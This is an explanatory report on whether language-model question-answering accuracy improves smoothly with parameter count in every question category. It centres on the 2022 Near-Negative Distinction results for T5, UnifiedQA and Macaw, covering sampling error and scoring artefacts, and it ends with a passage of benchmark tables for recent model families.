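# Does question-answering performance scale smoothly with model size in every question category?

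## Model size, question categories and what counts as smooth improvement

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers train it to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a huge collection of writing. After each batch of predictions, the training algorithm adjusts the network's numerical weights, called parameters, to make the true next token slightly more probable. A model's size is its number of parameters. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023), a survey of about 250 studies, gives the usual range as 100 million to 500 billion. Open models in 2026 have up to 1.6 trillion.

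Researchers compare models largely by asking them questions with known answers. Bigger models usually get more of them right, and the average score often climbs steadily with size. OpenAI's GPT-3 is the classic case. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained it in eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and reported relatively smooth gains with size on most tasks. They also plotted an average over 42 benchmarks (standard test sets), but warned readers not to treat that curve as a rigorous measure. An average can rise while the answers to some kinds of question get worse. Something similar happened in 2022 on a test built from human-graded answers, where scores rose with model size in some of the five question categories and stalled or fell in others.

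### Parameters, training text and compute

N is the parameter count, and D is the number of tokens the model reads in training. Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. For an ordinary model, C ≈ 6ND, because each token takes about two operations per parameter to process and about four more to work out the corrections to the weights. The largest GPT-3 model has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations.

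N on its own leaves out D, and D matters a great deal. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, took the compute budget of Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, and spent it on a model a quarter of the size that read 1.4 trillion tokens. The smaller model, Chinchilla, beat Gopher on a large range of tasks, and by more than 7 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Their formula for the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, shows where the gain comes from:

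L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the loss due to the unpredictability of language itself, the middle term is the loss from having too few parameters, and the last term is the loss from too little training. Adding parameters shrinks only the middle term.

The cleanest evidence about size therefore comes from a model family, meaning models of several sizes built with the same recipe. All eight GPT-3 models, for example, were trained on the same 300 billion tokens, though training compute still grows with N within a family. Token counts can differ widely between families. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a study of tasks on which larger models do worse, reports 28 billion for OpenAI's GPT-2 and 180 billion for Meta's OPT, so two models of equal N from those families would differ more than sixfold in C.

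Training recipes also improve from year to year. In *Densing Law of LLMs*, Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) estimated from five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code that the parameter count needed for a given score halves about every 3.3 months. In their example, a model of 2.4 billion parameters from February 2024 matched or beat one of 7 billion from the previous September. But the trend does not seem to hold for every kind of question. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested recall of facts of graded obscurity in 100 open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) and found no detectable gain over time at a given size. A chart that mixes models from different years may therefore distort the curve for reasoning questions but have little effect on the curve for obscure facts.

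Even the parameter count has become ambiguous. In a mixture-of-experts model each layer contains many parallel sub-networks, the experts. A router scores the experts for each token and applies only the top few, and the layer then adds up their outputs in proportion to the scores. As *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) explains, this separates the total parameter count from the active count, the parameters that work on any one token. The gap can be wide: Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives 816 billion total parameters and 42 billion active ones, about one in twenty. The amount of arithmetic per token follows the active count. Stored knowledge seems to follow the total. When Li related factual recall to size in mixture-of-experts models, total parameters gave an R² of 0.67 and active parameters 0.41. (R² is the share of the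 variation that a fitted curve accounts for; 1 is a perfect fit.)

Researchers also count parameters differently in ordinary models. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) counts only the parameters in linear layers, which leaves out the table that turns tokens into vectors, and stresses that its results depend on this definition. The companies behind the leading closed models do not publish parameter counts, so the evidence on size and question type comes mostly from open models and older families.

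### From a question to a score

In closed-book question answering, the model gets only the question and has to rely on what its parameters store. In reading comprehension, it also gets a passage, so the fact doesn't have to be in its parameters. There is no obvious reason why extra parameters should help both equally. Multiple choice is an answer format that testers can use with either.

A model's score also depends on how it is prompted, including whether the prompt contains worked examples. On WebQuestions, a closed-book set, the largest GPT-3 answered 14.4% of questions correctly when given only an instruction and 41.5% when also given a batch of examples.

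If the model writes its answer, a grader has to compare that text with a reference. The crude methods are exact match and word overlap. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) recommends using a second model, which is given the reference, to check whether the two answers agree.

Likelihood scoring skips the writing. A language model gives a probability for every possible next token, so multiplying these along a candidate answer yields the probability of the whole answer. In logarithms the product becomes a sum, where q is the question and a₁, a₂ and so on are the tokens of answer a:

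log P(a | q) = Σⱼ log p(aⱼ | q, a₁, …, aⱼ₋₁)

The candidate answer with the highest log-probability counts as the model's choice. Each token adds a negative number to the total, which penalizes long answers, so many testers divide by length, as *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) does. Brown and colleagues divided by length for most tasks, but for three benchmarks they divided by the probability of the answer without its question. *From Understanding to Generation* (2025) also uses a version with no wrong options, which adds up the log-probabilities of the correct answers and gives a continuous score instead of a percentage correct.

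These scoring choices can shift a score more than a large change in model size would. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) tested a one-billion-parameter model on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. It got 71.6% with the raw sum, 66.6% after division by the number of characters, and 61.2% after a correction for how probable each option is on its own. It got 33.1% when it had to write the answer and only an exact match counted. Rewording only the correct option, using the phrasing to which the model assigned the highest probability, raised likelihood accuracy by about 8 points.

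Evaluators must also choose between scoring each option on its own and listing the options so that the model picks a letter. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) calls these cloze and lettered scoring, and points out that the order of the options cannot matter under cloze scoring because the model never sees them together. If small models do poorly on lettered questions and large ones do well, the format will add a jump to the curve that is unrelated to the subject of the questions. Comparisons between open and closed models carry a similar risk because the two may be scored differently. The CompMath-MCQ evaluation, for example, used likelihoods for open models and written answers for closed ones, whose probabilities outsiders cannot obtain.

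Chance level is the score expected from random guessing: 25% with four options, 10% with ten, and close to zero for most written answers. If every small model scores at chance in a category, the results look flat and don't indicate how larger models will perform. Models can also score above chance without using the question. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question, and it reached 39% on MMLU and 41% on MMLU-Pro, a successor with ten options. A score of 41% on MMLU-Pro therefore need not reflect 31 points of knowledge above guessing, although this result does not prove that models take such shortcuts when they do see the question.

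### Categories by skill and by topic

Some studies sort questions by the skill they require, such as comprehension, common sense or reasoning, and others sort them by topic, such as history or science. Every question involves both a skill and a topic, so a question about why a general retreated, based on a passage about the battle, is comprehension under one scheme and history under the other. A finding that "science" scales well and a finding that "comprehension" scales badly can therefore concern some of the same questions. Brown and colleagues sorted their tests into nine groups that mix principles, since closed-book answering is a format, common-sense reasoning is a skill, and translation is a task.

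*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) introduces BenchHub, a collection of 839,000 questions from 54 benchmarks in which each question has separate subject and skill labels. Of the English questions, 65.1% fell outside their benchmark's advertised subjects, so a benchmark's name is a poor guide to its contents. That figure is approximate because a trained classifier assigned the labels, with an accuracy of 87% for subject and 97% for skill.

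Models with similar overall scores can also differ within categories. Among 15 open models, 29.5% of pairs ranked in opposite orders in Science and in Art & Sports. Pairs whose overall scores were within 5 points of each other had a median overall difference of 1.24 points, but they typically differed by about 5 points in each category. Some of these pairs include models from different developers, so size alone does not explain the differences, but they are large enough that an overall score is a weak guide to performance in any one category.

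### How a total can rise while a category falls

The total score is the average of the category scores, weighted by each category's share of the questions. Suppose 60% of the questions are in a category where accuracy rises from 50% to 70% between a small model and a large one, and the other 40% are in a category where it falls from 60% to 52%. The small model's total is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 60 = 54%, and the large model's is 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 52 = 62.8%. The totals alone show a gain of 8.8 points and hide the decline in the second category.

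The size of the gain depends on the mix of categories. With the shares reversed, the same two models score 56% and 59.2%. The total rises as long as the improving category makes up more than two sevenths of the test, or about 29%. The score can therefore improve even when most of the questions are in the category that gets worse. Real tests differ this much in their mix. By the BenchHub labels, more than half of the English MMLU is humanities and social science, while 76.1% of its Korean counterpart is science, technology and mathematics.

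### Four meanings of "smooth"

People use the word for at least four different properties, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

The loosest definition of smooth improvement is that the score never falls as model size grows. Suppose models with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 billion parameters score 26%, 26%, 27% and 70%. They meet this definition, but hardly anyone would call the pattern smooth. The definition is also too strict, because sampling noise can make a score fall. A score near 50% on a category of 100 questions has a standard error of 5 points, so a small dip between neighboring sizes may not reflect a real decline.

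Others mean that the scores lie close to a simple curve in log N, often a straight line. The slope of that line is the number of percentage points gained for each tenfold increase in parameters. In the example just given, the best line has a slope of 13.3 points and an R² of only 0.62. Scores can fit a line perfectly and still get worse at every step, as 60%, 57%, 54% and 51% would. A line can also fit many models well but leave large uncertainty about any one of them. Li's line relating recall of facts to log N has an R² of 0.91 over 93 models, yet an estimate of a model's size from its score has a 90% interval of about a factor of three in either direction.

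Forecasters apply a stricter standard, which is that results from small models must predict a larger model's score before anyone has tested it. A curve fitted afterwards to models of all sizes does not show that this is possible. Xiao and colleagues found such prediction difficult because most of their reference models, which had up to 0.8 billion parameters, scored no better than random guessing. They had to predict the loss first and then convert it into accuracy with an S-shaped curve, which they could fit only by including larger models that others had already trained.

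The last meaning of smooth improvement is that all categories improve at a similar rate. A total score cannot establish this, because steep rises at different model sizes can add up to a gentle slope. *The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) tested this indirectly by measuring how evenly 36 models from five families performed across the parts of 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. It used each model's own predictions to group questions that the model treated alike, so the groups do not necessarily match a list of skills or topics. Larger models performed less evenly than smaller ones in the Qwen and Llama families, but more evenly in Gemma and OLMo.

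## A reused set of human-graded answers: the 2022 result on five categories

The 2022 result comes from a side experiment on model size in a paper about evaluation methods. In *Near-Negative Distinction*, Laban, Wu and colleagues (2022) proposed an inexpensive way to test language models on answers that people had already graded for other models. To show one use for it, they tested three families of question-answering models and split the scores into five groups of questions.

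### Challenge300

Tafjord and Clark (2021) first published the questions, a hand-written set of 300 called Challenge300, in *General-Purpose Question-Answering with Macaw*. The paper also presented Macaw, a question-answering model from the Allen Institute for AI. They wanted awkward questions, such as whether you can sit and stand at the same time and how to divert an asteroid heading for the Earth.

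Tafjord and Clark sorted the questions into 22 loose categories of very unequal size. Science has 41 questions, common sense 38 and story understanding 25. Entity tracking (keeping track of people or things as they move around in a short story) has 13, and entity substitution (finding a substitute for a missing object) has 4. The other 17 categories share the remaining 179 questions, an average of about 10.5 each.

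With so few questions, people could grade every answer by hand. A correct answer scored 1, a partly correct one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. According to Salesforce's blog post *Near-Negative Distinction*, Macaw, with 11 billion parameters, averaged 75% and the largest GPT-3 averaged 65%. Macaw did better with about a sixteenth of the parameters. It had an advantage, though, because the Allen Institute had fine-tuned it for question answering by training it further on example questions with their answers.

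The graders saw answers only from the largest model in each family, so their grades alone cannot show how size affects answers within a family. Extending the grades to the smaller models would have required a new round of human grading.

### How graded answers become tests

Laban and colleagues got around this by testing the smaller models on existing answers instead of having them write new ones. For each question, they paired an answer the graders had marked correct with one they had marked wrong, and checked which of the two the model gave the higher probability. They called this a Near-Negative Distinction (NND) test. The wrong answer is a "near negative" because a real model produced it, so it is usually a more plausible mistake than a random wrong answer.

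The score for an answer is its log-probability divided by its number of tokens, n,

LL(a | q) = log P(a | q) / n

and the model passes if LL(good answer) > LL(bad answer). A coin toss would pass half the tests, so chance level is 50%.

Salesforce's *Near-Negative Distinction* (2022), the code repository for the method, lists two graded answers to the asteroid question. One version of Macaw earned full credit for "create a spacecraft to intercept and deflect the asteroid", and another earned nothing for "launch a space shuttle into orbit around it". Suppose the model under test splits the good answer into 10 tokens whose log-probabilities add up to −18, and the bad answer into 8 tokens that add up to −16. The averages per token are −1.8 and −2.0, so the good answer scores higher and the model passes. With totals instead of averages, the bad answer would score higher (−16 against −18) and the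 model would fail.

The graded answers yielded 829 such pairs, which Laban and colleagues sorted into five groups. The pairs vary a lot in what they require. In the entity group, one question describes someone putting two coins and a pen into an empty cup and asks how many coins the cup now holds. The good answer is "2 coins and a pen" and the bad one is "three". In the science group, one question asks why the sky reflects blue light. A model could choose the good answer, which mentions Rayleigh scattering, over the bad one, "Because God hates you", without knowing any physics.

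Before looking at model size, Laban and colleagues checked whether NND pass rates agree with human grades. For question answering, the ranking of models by pass rate correlated at 0.67 with the human ranking, where 1 is full agreement and −1 is the exact reverse. The gaps between models' pass rates correlated at 0.86 with the gaps in human grades. The best results from standard automatic metrics, which compare a model's answer with a reference text, were 0.40 and 0.63. But the check covered only three models, since OpenAI had not released GPT-3, and each was the largest of its family, so it did not test whether pass rates would rank a small and a large model from the same family as human graders would.

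### Pass rates by model size

The experiment tested T5 at four sizes, UnifiedQA at five and Macaw at three. T5 is a Google model trained to fill in gaps in web text. For this experiment, it was also fine-tuned on Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. T5's five sizes are Small (about 60 million parameters), Base (220 million), Large (770 million), 3B (3 billion) and 11B (11 billion). The T5 runs left out Base, and Macaw exists only from Large upward.

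UnifiedQA is T5 fine-tuned on question sets in several formats, and Macaw is a version of UnifiedQA with another round of training. According to AllenAI's *macaw* (2021), the model's code repository, that last round used elementary science questions with written explanations. Agreement between UnifiedQA and Macaw is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between two models with separate origins. Macaw's extra science training may also have raised its science scores in particular, although all three sizes received it.

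Overall pass rates rose gradually with size for UnifiedQA and Macaw. T5's pass rate peaked at the Large size, which the researchers had not expected, and T5 did worse overall than the other two families. The researchers discussed results for the five categories only for UnifiedQA and Macaw. Performance improved steadily with size on common sense, creativity and science questions, but stalled or got worse on comprehension and entity questions. They concluded that a smaller model might be better for someone interested in one kind of question.

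The sizes of these changes are hard to determine because the paper shows the pass rates as curves in a figure, and neither the repository nor the blog post gives the underlying numbers. According to the paper, performance in the two weak groups "stagnates or decreases", which could mean a drop of one point or ten.

The paper does give numbers for a different task, in which models write quiz questions instead of answering them, and these give some idea of how much results change with model size. From Macaw-3B to Macaw-11B, the overall pass rate rose from 69.2% to 70.6%. The 11B model did 4.7 points better on tests where the bad question missed its target and 0.3 points better where it relied on the wrong part of the passage, but 1.0 point worse where it was badly worded. There were 711 tests of that last type, so a one-point difference is well within sampling error. If the changes in the question-answering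 figure are of a similar size, some of them are too small to be meaningful.

The models date from 2020 and 2021, the largest has 11 billion parameters, and much of their skill came from fine-tuning on question sets. The result therefore doesn't establish how performance scales in the far larger general-purpose models that replaced them. A 2026 experiment that varied model size across twelve topics provides more direct evidence on that.

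### What the two weak groups contain

Laban and colleagues use two names for one of the two weak groups. They call it "Comparison" when they describe their data, and their example question asks for the difference between a noun and a verb. When they report the results, they call it "Comprehension", which is also its name in the code repository. Comparing two concepts is a different skill from understanding a passage. The group's flat scores therefore have some bearing on reading comprehension if it includes the 25 questions on story understanding, but none if it consists mainly of questions like the one about nouns and verbs.

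The paper does not list which of the original categories went into which group. The counts also don't match. Tafjord and Clark have 22 categories, while Laban and colleagues count 20, and the paper has 829 tests, while the repository has 807. None of this suggests that the result is wrong, but anyone reproducing the category curves would have to guess at some of the choices behind them.

The entity group has a clearer name but may be very small. The two original categories with "entity" in their names hold only 17 questions in total, though the paper doesn't rule out that Laban and colleagues added others. "Entity" also has a narrow meaning here. The cup example tests whether a model can keep count of objects in a scene, whereas recalling a fact about a person or place depends heavily on how often that entity appears in the training text, so a model could improve at one and not the other.

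Even the cup example does not test tracking alone, because its two answers differ in form as well as value. The wrong answer, "three", is the kind of bare number that usually follows a "how many" question, and the right one is oddly worded as "2 coins and a pen". A model that has learned to expect a bare number might therefore give "three" the higher probability and fail the test, even if it would have written "two" on its own. Larger models might be more prone to this if they have learned the usual form of an answer better, though nobody has tested that on these pairs.

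### Sampling error in small categories

How far could the scores move by luck alone? Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions. If a model gets a share p of n independent questions right, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

and the usual 95% interval reaches 1.96 standard errors to either side. At a pass rate of 70% on 17 questions, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/17) = 0.111, which gives a margin of about 22 points each way. An even split of the 829 tests would put about 166 in each group, with a margin of 7 points. The table applies the same formula to other sets of questions.

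| Set of questions or tests | Number, if independent | 95% margin at a 70% pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Entity tracking and substitution | 17 | ±22 points |
| Story understanding | 25 | ±18 points |
| Common sense | 38 | ±15 points |
| Science | 41 | ±14 points |
| A fifth of the NND tests | 166 | ±7 points |
| All NND tests | 829 | ±3 points |

The formula becomes unreliable when there are few questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests in which they knew each model's true accuracy and counted how often the interval contained it. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they did worse. At the extreme, the formula gives a perfect score a margin of zero. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval instead, which pulls the estimate toward 50% when data are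 scarce. For a model that passes 12 of 17 tests, the usual formula gives a range of 49% to 92%, and the Wilson interval is 47% to 87%. Both ranges are too wide to support much of a conclusion about the entity group.

The 7-point margin for a group of 166 tests is also too small, because several tests usually come from the same question and so are not independent. If five models answered a question, two correctly and three incorrectly, their answers form six pairs, the most that five answers can produce. The 829 tests must therefore come from at least 139 questions, and they cannot come from more than 300, so an average group covers between 28 and 60 questions. If a model always passed or failed all the pairs from a question together, the margin for such a group would be between 12 and 17 points. The true margin is probably between 7 points and that range, because pairs from one question share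 some but not all of their answers.

Miller found that this kind of overlap can greatly increase the standard error. On DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points when he accounted for the shared passages. On RACE-H, a set of high-school reading exams, it rose by only 10%. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles a similar problem by resampling whole questions, so that everything derived from one question stays together. That would work for the NND tests too, but with only 17 questions there would be little to resample. Bowyer and colleagues found that standard corrections for grouped questions also give unreliable intervals when there is little data.

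So far these margins apply to one model's score. The scaling result concerns the difference between two models, and here the design helps. Both models face the same questions, so an unusually hard batch lowers both scores and largely cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. Miller gives the standard error of the difference as

SE_diff = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

where r is the correlation between the two models' results, question by question. Take two models that both pass about 70% of 166 independent tests. If they had taken separate tests, the margin on the difference would be about 10 points. On the same tests it falls to 7 points with a correlation of 0.5, and to 4.4 points with a correlation of 0.8. Two sizes from one family, with the same training data, may well have a high correlation.

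Even with pairing, a group of 17 questions is too small to reliably detect anything but a large drop. Suppose each question supplies one test. If size made no real difference, each question on which the two models differed would be equally likely to favor either model. Five such questions would all favor the same model by chance 6.25% of the time, and six would do so 3.1% of the time. A conventional 5% test would therefore need at least six questions to go from pass to fail, with none going the other way, which is a drop of 35 points. Nothing in the paper's description suggests a drop that large.

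UnifiedQA's five sizes give four steps from one size to the next, and Macaw's three give two, so there are 30 steps across the five categories. Even if every category truly improved with size, scores would probably drop at a few of those steps.

The evidence that scores rise with model size in three groups is stronger than the evidence that they don't in the other two. If size made no difference, all 120 orderings of UnifiedQA's five scores in a group would be about equally likely, and only one of them rises at every step. Three such groups would be hard to explain by luck, assuming that "steadily" means at every step. In the two weak groups, this much noise could make a slow improvement look like a flat or slightly falling curve.

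### The largest models' own mistakes

Besides sampling error, the tests may be biased against the largest models, because those models wrote the bad answers and Laban and colleagues then tested some of the same models. A model usually writes words to which it gives a high probability. Macaw-11B wrote the answer about putting a space shuttle into orbit around the asteroid, so it probably gives that answer a high score and may therefore fail the test. A smaller Macaw might have written something equally wrong, but nobody graded its answers, so its mistakes are not in the tests.

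The effect reverses when the largest model was right, since the good answer in the pair may then be its own. Its pass rate would therefore tend to rise in categories where it had answered well and fall where it had answered badly. Tafjord and Clark report entity-tracking failures by Macaw, so some of the apparent decline with size in the entity group could come from this effect, even if the larger model follows objects as well as the smaller one. How much it contributes is unknown, but one could measure it by removing every pair that contains an answer from the family under test and recomputing the curves.

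T5's peak at the Large size also looks more like an effect of the test than a property of the models. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) fine-tuned T5 to write answers to closed-book questions, and its scores rose with size on every question set they tried. On Natural Questions, Base scored 25.9, Large 28.5, 3B 30.4 and 11B 32.6. On the development set of TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, the score rose from 28.7 for Large to 42.3 for 11B. These questions differ from those in Challenge300, so the results do not strictly contradict each other. But T5 had been trained on Natural Questions to give short factual answers, while NND required it to choose between sentences that other models had written in other styles. The probabilities it assigns to such sentences may be a poor measure of the knowledge stored in it.

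Automatic scoring can mark correct written answers wrong, which is part of the case for NND. Roberts and colleagues checked 150 T5 answers that had been marked wrong automatically and found that only 62% really were. In about 13% of cases the model had phrased a correct answer differently, and in another 13% the answer key was incomplete. The remaining questions were unanswerable without more context. NND avoids this problem because it never compares a new answer with a reference.

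Laban and colleagues acknowledge several limitations of NND. A model with poorly calibrated probabilities might write a good answer but rank other answers poorly, and so score low on NND. The tests contain only mistakes that earlier models made, so they miss new kinds of errors that later models introduce. Differences in punctuation and capitalization between models can also shift the probabilities. The researchers therefore recommend NND as a temporary extension of a human evaluation, useful for a few generations of models, and still regard human grading as the gold standard.

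Human grading would be feasible here. AllenAI's repository includes the answers that Macaw models of different sizes wrote to the Challenge300 questions. Someone could grade the answers to the 17 entity questions in an afternoon and see whether the larger models really do worse when they answer in their own words. The result would still have the sampling error of 17 questions, but it would not depend on likelihoods or on one model's mistakes.

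### The same models on larger tests

Tafjord and Clark also ran Macaw on established question sets at each size. From 770 million to 11 billion parameters, its scores rose on three reading-comprehension sets, but by less than on two science sets. It gained 3.5 points on SQuAD 2.0, which asks about Wikipedia paragraphs and includes questions that the paragraph does not answer. It gained 4.9 on BoolQ, which asks yes/no questions about a passage, and 8.5 on RACE, which is drawn from English exams in Chinese schools. On the science sets, it gained 14.8 points on ARC and 17.0 on OpenBookQA. The size range covers about 1.15 tenfold increases, so each tenfold increase added between about 3 points, on SQuAD 2.0, and nearly 15, on OpenBookQA.

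*UnifiedQA* (Khashabi, Min and colleagues, 2020) gives a fuller picture because it reports scores for all five model sizes on 25 test columns. The tests use different scoring rules, so the useful comparisons in this selection are along the rows.

| Test | Kind of question | Small | Base | Large | 3B | 11B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | School science | 35.9 | 42.4 | 54.4 | 66.7 | 75.6 |
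| OpenBookQA | School science | 50.4 | 59.0 | 68.4 | 80.8 | 86.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | Common sense | 32.8 | 45.0 | 60.9 | 71.3 | 76.2 |
| RACE | Reading exam | 56.0 | 70.3 | 78.1 | 83.2 | 87.3 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Reading | 67.6 | 78.1 | 85.9 | 87.4 | 89.6 |
| Quoref | Reading: who or what a word refers to | 25.6 | 40.0 | 45.5 | 60.4 | 63.5 |
| NewsQA | Reading news articles | 51.1 | 54.2 | 48.5 | 59.6 | 58.9 |
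| MultiRC | Reading, yes/no questions only | 46.9 | 64.8 | 54.2 | 62.6 | 59.9 |

The 25 columns contain 100 steps from one size to the next. The score rises in 94 of them, stays level in one and falls in five. All five falls are in reading tests, with two in NewsQA, two in MultiRC and one in a version of ROPES that experts had altered to break familiar patterns. Scores in science and common sense rise at every step. This gives some support to the idea that comprehension improves less regularly than the other categories. But scores on most of the reading tests also rise at every step, and even those on NewsQA and MultiRC end well above where they started.

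Quoref is the test in this collection closest to entity tracking, since its questions require working out which person or thing a word refers to. UnifiedQA's score rises with each increase in model size, from 25.6 to 63.5 on Quoref and from 27.6 to 55.3 on an altered version of it. The same model family's entity scores supposedly stalled or fell on the NND tests. The Quoref results make a general decline on entity questions unlikely, but they can't rule out a weakness in the narrower skill of keeping count of coins in a cup, because Quoref doesn't test that.

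Reading gained less than science partly because of a ceiling effect. UnifiedQA already scored about 86 on both SQuAD 2.0 and BoolQ at the Large size, which left only about 14 points to gain. It is fairer to compare the gains as shares of the points remaining to 100. From Large to 11B, UnifiedQA gained 26% of those points on SQuAD 2.0, 29% on BoolQ, 42% on RACE, 46% on ARC-Challenge and 56% on OpenBookQA. The order is almost the same as in raw points, but the differences are much smaller. OpenBookQA gained nearly five times as much as SQuAD 2.0 in raw points, but only about twice as much by this measure. RACE also comes close to ARC-Challenge, so reading and science are not sharply separated.

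Another possible reason for the gap is that a supplied passage partly substitutes for extra parameters. Macaw's scores on ARC allow a rough check, because AllenAI reports them for the same development questions with and without related text from a science corpus. On the easier questions, going from 770 million to 11 billion parameters added 21.0 points without the text and 8.7 with it. The text helped the small model most, raising its score from 63.9% to 82.5%, while the largest model's score rose from 84.9% to 91.2%. Part of this difference is because the largest model had less room to improve. But on the harder ARC-Challenge questions, where no score was above 77%, the larger size still added less with the text (19.7 points) than without it (24.1).

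## Published scores of model families that come in several sizes

The 2022 experiment stopped at 11 billion parameters and had only a few dozen questions in a typical category. Developers routinely publish benchmark scores for whole model families, often from much larger tests. They seldom sort the results by kind of question, but readers can do so if they know what each benchmark asks. In families released in 2025 and 2026, closed-book recall of facts keeps improving with model size, up to the largest open models. Scores for answering from a supplied text rise quickly with size and then cluster near the maximum. Results for science and common-sense questions are less consistent, and depend on the test and on whether the model reasons before it answers.

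### GPT-3, Gopher and the 2021 study of common sense

GPT-3's average score over 42 benchmarks rose steadily with model size when the prompt contained only an instruction, and faster when it also contained worked examples. Scores on individual tasks varied more, and Brown and colleagues found that some tasks stayed hard even for the largest model. Its results also differed within reading comprehension, where it did poorly on RACE and QuAC but scored 85.0 out of 100 on CoQA, which, like QuAC, consists of conversations about a passage.

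In its 2021 paper on Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, DeepMind compared the gains from scale across groups of tasks. The gains were largest in reading comprehension, fact-checking and the detection of toxic language, and smaller in logical and mathematical reasoning. Macaw, by contrast, improved less with size in reading than in science. One likely reason is that Macaw's training included reading-comprehension sets, so even its small versions scored high in reading.

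Li, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models*, looked more closely at one category. They took Gopher and five smaller models trained on the same dataset, the smallest with 44 million parameters, and gave them four multiple-choice tests:

- HellaSwag asks for the most sensible ending to a short description of an everyday event.
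- PIQA asks which of two methods would accomplish a practical task.
- Social IQa asks how people would feel or react in a situation.
- WinoGrande asks which of two people or things a sentence refers to.

The evaluation used likelihood scoring, averaged per token. It also included an answer-only baseline, in which the model scored the options without the question. This baseline should stay at chance level if the options contain no clues to the answer.

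| Test | Score with the question, 44M to 280B | Answer-only baseline, 44M to 280B | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 28.0 to 79.1 | 25.8 to 57.0 | 2.2 to 22.1 |
| WinoGrande | 51.3 to 71.1 | 48.5 to 50.8 | 2.8 to 20.3 |
| Social IQa | 42.0 to 50.2 | 35.5 to 36.3 | 6.5 to 13.9 |
| PIQA | 62.6 to 80.5 | 60.2 to 73.2 | 2.4 to 7.3 |

Scores with the question rose with each increase in model size on all four tests. On PIQA, the baseline score without the question rose by 13.0 points and the score with it by 17.9, so most of the apparent progress did not require the question. Li and colleagues concluded that larger models are also better at exploiting surface cues, and that the gap between the two scores is the fairer measure of common sense. The gap may be too strict a measure, though, because rejecting a method that could not work for any goal may take some knowledge of the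 physical world, even without reading the question.

The curves also had different shapes. WinoGrande stayed within about two points of chance up to 417 million parameters, then gained about 6 points at each of the next three sizes. Social IQa gained only 8.2 points over the whole range, but 16.6 with 64 worked examples in the prompt, so changing the prompt doubled the apparent effect of size.

The researchers extended straight lines through these results and estimated that a model would need at least 1.4 trillion parameters to match people on HellaSwag, and more than 100 trillion on the other three tests. They assumed that the training recipe would stay the same, but it changed. By 2025, a model with 27 billion parameters had scored higher than Gopher on all four tests.

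### Four kinds of question in recent families

That model belongs to the Gemma 3 family. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) covers all four kinds of question at sizes from 1 to 27 billion parameters. It gives separate results for base models, which have only learned to predict text, and for tuned models, which were trained further to follow instructions and solve problems.

Other developers report fewer of these scores. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) has no closed-book or common-sense scores. Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) covers Alibaba's models from 0.6 to 235 billion parameters, but none of its 15 base-model benchmarks is a closed-book or common-sense test. Two outside studies provide some of the missing Qwen3 scores. *KoSimpleQA* (2025) tests recall of facts in Korean, and *An Empirical Study of Qwen3 Quantization* (2025) includes common-sense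 scores for versions compressed to 4 bits per parameter, which usually lowers accuracy somewhat.

Two further releases each include two mixture-of-experts models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) covers models with 117 billion and 21 billion total parameters. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, covers Flash, with 284 billion total parameters, and Pro, with 1.6 trillion.

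SimpleQA consists of short factual questions chosen to be hard for language models, and SimpleQA-Verified is a corrected set of 1,000 of those questions. FACTS Grounding tests whether a long answer stays faithful to a supplied document. RULER tests how well models find and combine items planted in a long text. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions with four answer options, and GPQA Diamond is its most carefully checked subset, with 198 questions.

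| Kind of question | Test | Family and sizes, in billions of parameters | Scores, smallest model to largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact recall | TriviaQA | Gemma 3 base: 1, 4, 12, 27 | 39.8, 65.8, 78.2, 85.5 |
| Fact recall | Natural Questions | Gemma 3 base: 1, 4, 12, 27 | 9.5, 20.0, 31.4, 36.1 |
| Fact recall | SimpleQA | Gemma 3 tuned: 1, 4, 12, 27 | 2.2, 4.0, 6.3, 10.0 |
| Fact recall | KoSimpleQA | Qwen3 with reasoning: 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 | 0.8, 2.4, 4.9, 7.8 |
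| Fact recall | SimpleQA | gpt-oss: 21, 117 | 6.7, 16.8 |
| Fact recall | SimpleQA-Verified | DeepSeek-V4 base: 284, 1,600 | 30.1, 55.2 |
| Supplied text | DROP | Gemma 3 base: 1, 4, 12, 27 | 42.4, 60.1, 72.2, 77.2 |
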